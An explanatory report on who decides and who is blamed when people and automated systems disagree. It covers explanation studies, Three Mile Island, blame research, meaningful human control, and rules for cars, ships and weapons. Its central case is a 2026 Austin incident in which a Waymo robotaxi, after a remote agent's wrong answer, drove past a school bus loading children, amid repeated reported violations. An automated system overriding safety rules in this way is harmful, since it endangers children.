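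In a 2016 study by Mercado and colleagues, participants managed a mixed fleet of simulated vehicles, and the software offered a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. In three of the eight missions in each block, the first choice was wrong because it didn't account for outside information such as the commander's intentions. The software showed only basic information about its plans in one block, added the reasons for them in another, and in a third also showed how uncertain the outcome was.

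When recommendations came with more explanation, people more often accepted the right ones and rejected the wrong ones, without taking longer or reporting more workload. This is stronger evidence than NASA's ratings because each decision had a correct answer. It also counters the sensible objection that reading the explanations would take up the time the software was supposed to save.

The benefit of an explanation depends on the kind of mistake. If a planner gives distance as its reason for sending a boat, an operator who has just heard that the commander wants the boat kept in reserve can see what the planner left out. The same explanation is little help if a faulty sensor got the distance wrong, and the operator may be more likely to accept the recommendation because the reason is clear and convincing. People also have more reason to read explanations from software that was wrong three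 times in eight than from software that rarely fails.

This may partly explain why explanations have worked less well elsewhere, as in the experiments without feedback that Berger and colleagues re-examined. Mercado's participants also had information that the software lacked. A remote helper who can see a police officer waving traffic through has the same advantage over a robotaxi stopped at a red light. A driver with three seconds to take the wheel has no time to read an explanation.

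## Who decides when person and machine disagree, and who is responsible

Explaining a decision doesn't always settle a disagreement, and often there is no time to explain. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whose judgement prevails. They can let the person overrule the machine at any time, let the machine refuse instructions that it calculates to be unsafe, or make authority depend on the situation. Their choice ought to affect who is held responsible for an accident, although people don't always blame whoever had control.

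### Three rules for settling a disagreement

| Rule | If the person is wrong | If the machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person can always overrule | The mistake takes effect | The person can correct it, given enough time and information |
| The machine can refuse | The machine blocks the mistake if it can detect it | The machine may block a correct instruction |
| Authority depends on the situation | The mistake takes effect only where the person has authority | The mistake takes effect unless the machine refers the decision to the person |

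*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes an accident in which people wrongly overruled an automatic system. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought the system had too much water and shut them off. More than a third of the uranium core melted. An automatic system that could override the operators might have prevented this. But the control room also had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. A better display might have prevented the mistake without taking away their authority.

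Robotaxi companies say that their vehicles can reject suggestions from remote helpers. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. But software can also reject good suggestions, for example if it mistakes a plastic bag for a child.

*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) proposes a version of the rule in which authority depends on the situation. Each part of the system has an "authorised power", the range of actions it may take without approval from the part above it. Before acting, it predicts the consequences. If the prediction is doubtful or the action would exceed a set limit, it refers the decision upwards, if necessary to the human team leader. A drone might change altitude freely within an agreed corridor but need approval to leave it. This saves the leader's attention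 for difficult decisions, but it depends on the software recognising which decisions it can't handle reliably.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened.

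An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

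The car acted correctly until it asked for help, and the agent's answer then in effect overruled it. Yet all seven companies that Senator Markey questioned say their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality", according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Five weeks after the incident in Austin, Waymo gave a similar assurance that its cars are designed to refuse unsafe paths.

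Waymo's statement about paths may be true but not cover this case. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors and will detect a cyclist who is there. But the agent in Michigan answered a factual question, which the car had sent because its software had not settled it. Once the software accepts that the signals are off, it can treat driving past as legal and safe, provided the lane is clear. This is only a likely explanation, since the NTSB has not established why the car accepted the answer. The car could presumably still have braked for a child it detected in the road, but drivers have to stop for school buses because a child may run out too late for anyone to brake.

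Designers could let either the software or the agent hold the car, but require both to agree before it moves. Suppose agents mistake an active bus for an inactive one 1% of the time, and the software's own best guess is wrong 5% of the time. The car would pass one active bus in 100 if the agent's answer were final, but only one in 2,000 (0.01 × 0.05) if both had to agree. The improvement would be smaller if glare on the camera misled them both. Cars would also wait more often behind buses that had finished loading, though that seems reasonable near a school.

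### What investigators have yet to establish

The NTSB was still investigating all aspects of the incident when it published its account in March 2026, and had not determined the probable cause. To do so, it would need to know what the agent could see and why the agent's answer was wrong. Senator Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Given the agent's location, problems specific to Waymo's overseas staff are an unlikely cause, but the images could still have been outdated or unclear.

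The NTSB can only recommend changes. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months. He also notes that regulators and companies have often failed to act on its earlier recommendations about automated vehicles. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has more power because its investigations can lead to recalls.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November. Waymo had recalled its cars the previous December because they could slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. Waymo said it had finished updating the software by mid-November 2025, but most of the reported violations happened after that. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car set off while a student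 was crossing, and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the cars have stopped committing school bus violations. Koopman points out that the reports came mainly from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. Districts without cameras have to rely on witnesses.

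*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop running its cars near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. Although the district was best placed to see the danger, it could not overrule the company or its cars.

### The moral crumple zone

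Waymo says in its letter that it immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes and retrains them before they return to live work. This is a sensible way to maintain standards, but an agent may face a consequence within hours, while investigators may need a year or more to decide whether the car should have accepted the agent's answer.

Elish describes the danger of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology. This can happen without a company planning it, because the operator's action is easy to see and describe, while the decisions of designers and managers are spread over years.

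At Three Mile Island, managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters, and the control room was badly designed for an emergency. The presidential commission recognised these problems, but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor. Newspapers mostly blamed human error. The operators did make a serious mistake, but Elish's point is that they received most of the blame even though other people had created the conditions that made the mistake easy.

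The Uber crash in Tempe is a harder case. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Only the operator received a criminal sentence, three years of supervised probation, after pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had not been watching the road, but Uber had more control over the risk because it had made the design and staffing decisions that left so much depending on her.

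These are selected cases, so they can't show how often people blame operators unfairly. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022). They recruited 250 people online, of whom 238 passed the attention checks. Each read one of five versions of a story in which a car drove itself successfully for a long time, met something it could not handle and told the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed.

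In one version, the driver had been paying full attention. In the others, they had been looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how aware the driver was, how able they were to prevent the crash, and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

Participants understood that distraction made it harder to take over, and they rated distracted drivers' awareness about 31 points lower than that of attentive ones. But they did not blame distracted drivers less. In the researchers' statistical model, the manufacturer received about 56 points less responsibility than the driver, and the car about 65 points less. Distraction added about 10 points to the driver's share, with no detectable difference between drivers who had chosen to read and those who had drifted into a daydream.

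Many participants reasoned that the driver had chosen to use the car and should have known what it required. This argument is fair against someone who reads the news for several minutes, but much weaker against someone whose mind wanders, since experiments on monitoring suggest that almost anyone's mind will. Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants about that research, so they can't say whether it would have changed the ratings. Their participants were also young, with a median age of 25, and most had rarely or never driven a partly automated car. A jury that hears expert evidence about a real death might divide the blame differently.

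### Meaningful human control

If responsibility should match control, somebody has to define how much control is enough. A veto isn't sufficient by itself, as the Patriot crews' failure to use theirs showed. Philosophers and engineers have therefore developed the idea of meaningful human control, which has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
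- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace responsibility for the system's behaviour to at least one person.

The relevant people do not have to be at the controls. A robotaxi with nobody inside could meet the tracking condition if it reliably responded to the reasons behind traffic law, such as protecting children near a bus. The car in Austin responded to those reasons when it stopped, but not when it drove on.

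A company could meet a simple version of the tracing condition by writing one employee's name on a form, which would create the kind of scapegoat Elish describes. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version that gives some protection against this. In that version, people must also have enough ability and authority to control the outcome, and the person answerable must be aware of the responsibility. The people and the system also need compatible representations of the situation, and designers must define the conditions, including moral ones, in which the system may operate.

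George and colleagues tried to measure some of this in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 repeatedly overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h on a two-lane road. They could steer but not brake. In half of the automated runs, they shared the steering with the automation. In the other half, the automation steered until the driver pushed the wheel, and resumed about a second after the driver stopped pushing. At some point in every automated run, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a collision.

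After each run, drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. The researchers compared these ratings with measurements of their driving. When drivers shared the steering with the automation, they reacted sooner to its failure, used less force and kept a longer time margin from the motorcyclist. These results support Abbink, a co-author, who had argued for sharing the controls. But the drivers knew that the automation might fail, and the version with traded control gave no warning or take-over request, so shared control was not tested against the best possible alternative.

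George and colleagues predicted 15 relationships between drivers' behaviour and their feelings of control, but confirmed only that drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions. Contrary to another prediction, people who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to report more control, possibly because a late correction has to be larger and so feels more like an achievement.

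The car followed a recorded path, and its settings did not adapt to the driver. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel understood by adjusting the steering forces, without making the car more responsive to their reasons. Ratings like these can show what annoys or reassures drivers, but a regulator could not use them to certify that a person has meaningful control. The regulator would need to test whether people can change the outcome when the automation fails, which is closer to what the reaction times measured.

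### How current rules assign duties

Lawmakers can't wait for an agreed measure of control. They have mostly given duties to particular people or companies, and the results differ widely.

| Rules | Who answers for what the system does | What the person must be able to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | The company behind an authorised self-driving system | Take over when the car requests it, if the design includes a person in charge | Became law in 2024, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
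| Germany's law on autonomous driving | The vehicle's owner is liable for damage, and a technical supervisor has separate duties | Approve manoeuvres and shut the system off | In force since 2021 |
| Germany's ordinance on remote driving | The remote driver, who has a driver's duties, and the owner | Drive the vehicle from a distance | Five-year trial from December 2025 |
| International code for autonomous ships | A human master, aboard or ashore | Intervene when necessary | Voluntary code due for adoption in May 2026, with a mandatory one planned for 2032 |
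| US policy on autonomous weapons | Commanders and operators | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Reissued in January 2023 |

Britain's Act comes closest to answering Elish's objection. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* reports that the Law Commissions, whose recommendations led to the Act, regarded levels of automation as legally meaningless. They wanted one set of rules for vehicles that drive themselves and another for everything else. Under the Act, a person in the driving seat of an authorised car is a "user-in-charge" and is not guilty of offences arising from how the car drives itself. The company that obtained the authorisation is responsible for how the car drives itself. If the car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

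The protection has limits. The user-in-charge is still responsible for things such as insurance and the car's condition, and becomes responsible for the driving once the car has requested a takeover and the time allowed has run out. If that time is too short, someone who isn't ready to drive will become responsible. The Act also leaves drivers of Level 2 cars fully responsible, the situation that worried Beckers and colleagues, though it does restrict marketing that could make them think their car is self-driving.

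German law distinguishes a technical supervisor from a remote driver, though the two jobs could look identical in a control room. The supervisor oversees a self-driving vehicle but doesn't have to watch it constantly. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself in a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and give the supervisor the information needed to approve or reject it. The supervisor can switch the system off at any time, but the vehicle must reject any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. A remote driver has the same duties as any other driver.

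This is the most carefully worked-out answer to who can overrule whom, but it might not have prevented the mistake in Austin. A vehicle can refuse a dangerous manoeuvre only if its software recognises the danger, and a wrong answer from the supervisor could hide that danger from the software.

At sea, the master is traditionally responsible. Committees of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, agreed in 2023 to keep a human master for every autonomous ship, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master may be ashore and, under some conditions, may be responsible for several ships, but must be able to intervene. *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), a review of research relevant to autonomous ships, warns that someone monitoring a trouble-free ship in open water may become bored and passive. A master in that state would have the legal authority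 to intervene but would not be ready to use it. The agency's timetable allows several years of experience with the voluntary code before the mandatory one, and that experience might show how many ships one master can command in practice.

The American weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. This is widely misunderstood as requiring a person to approve every attack, but it could mean setting limits on time, area and type of target beforehand. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits they intended, it must break off or request further instructions. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The flexibility over human approval is understandable, since some attacks leave no time for it. But "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and the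 Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress because it is a departmental policy, not a statute.

The United States has no comparable federal rule for robotaxis' remote helpers. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in March that he was working on a bill that would set standards for helpers' locations, helpers' qualifications and connection delays, and require companies to report more about the helpers' work. The helper in the Austin case was already in the United States, on one of Waymo's faster connections, so a rule about when a car may act on a helper's answer would address that case more directly.
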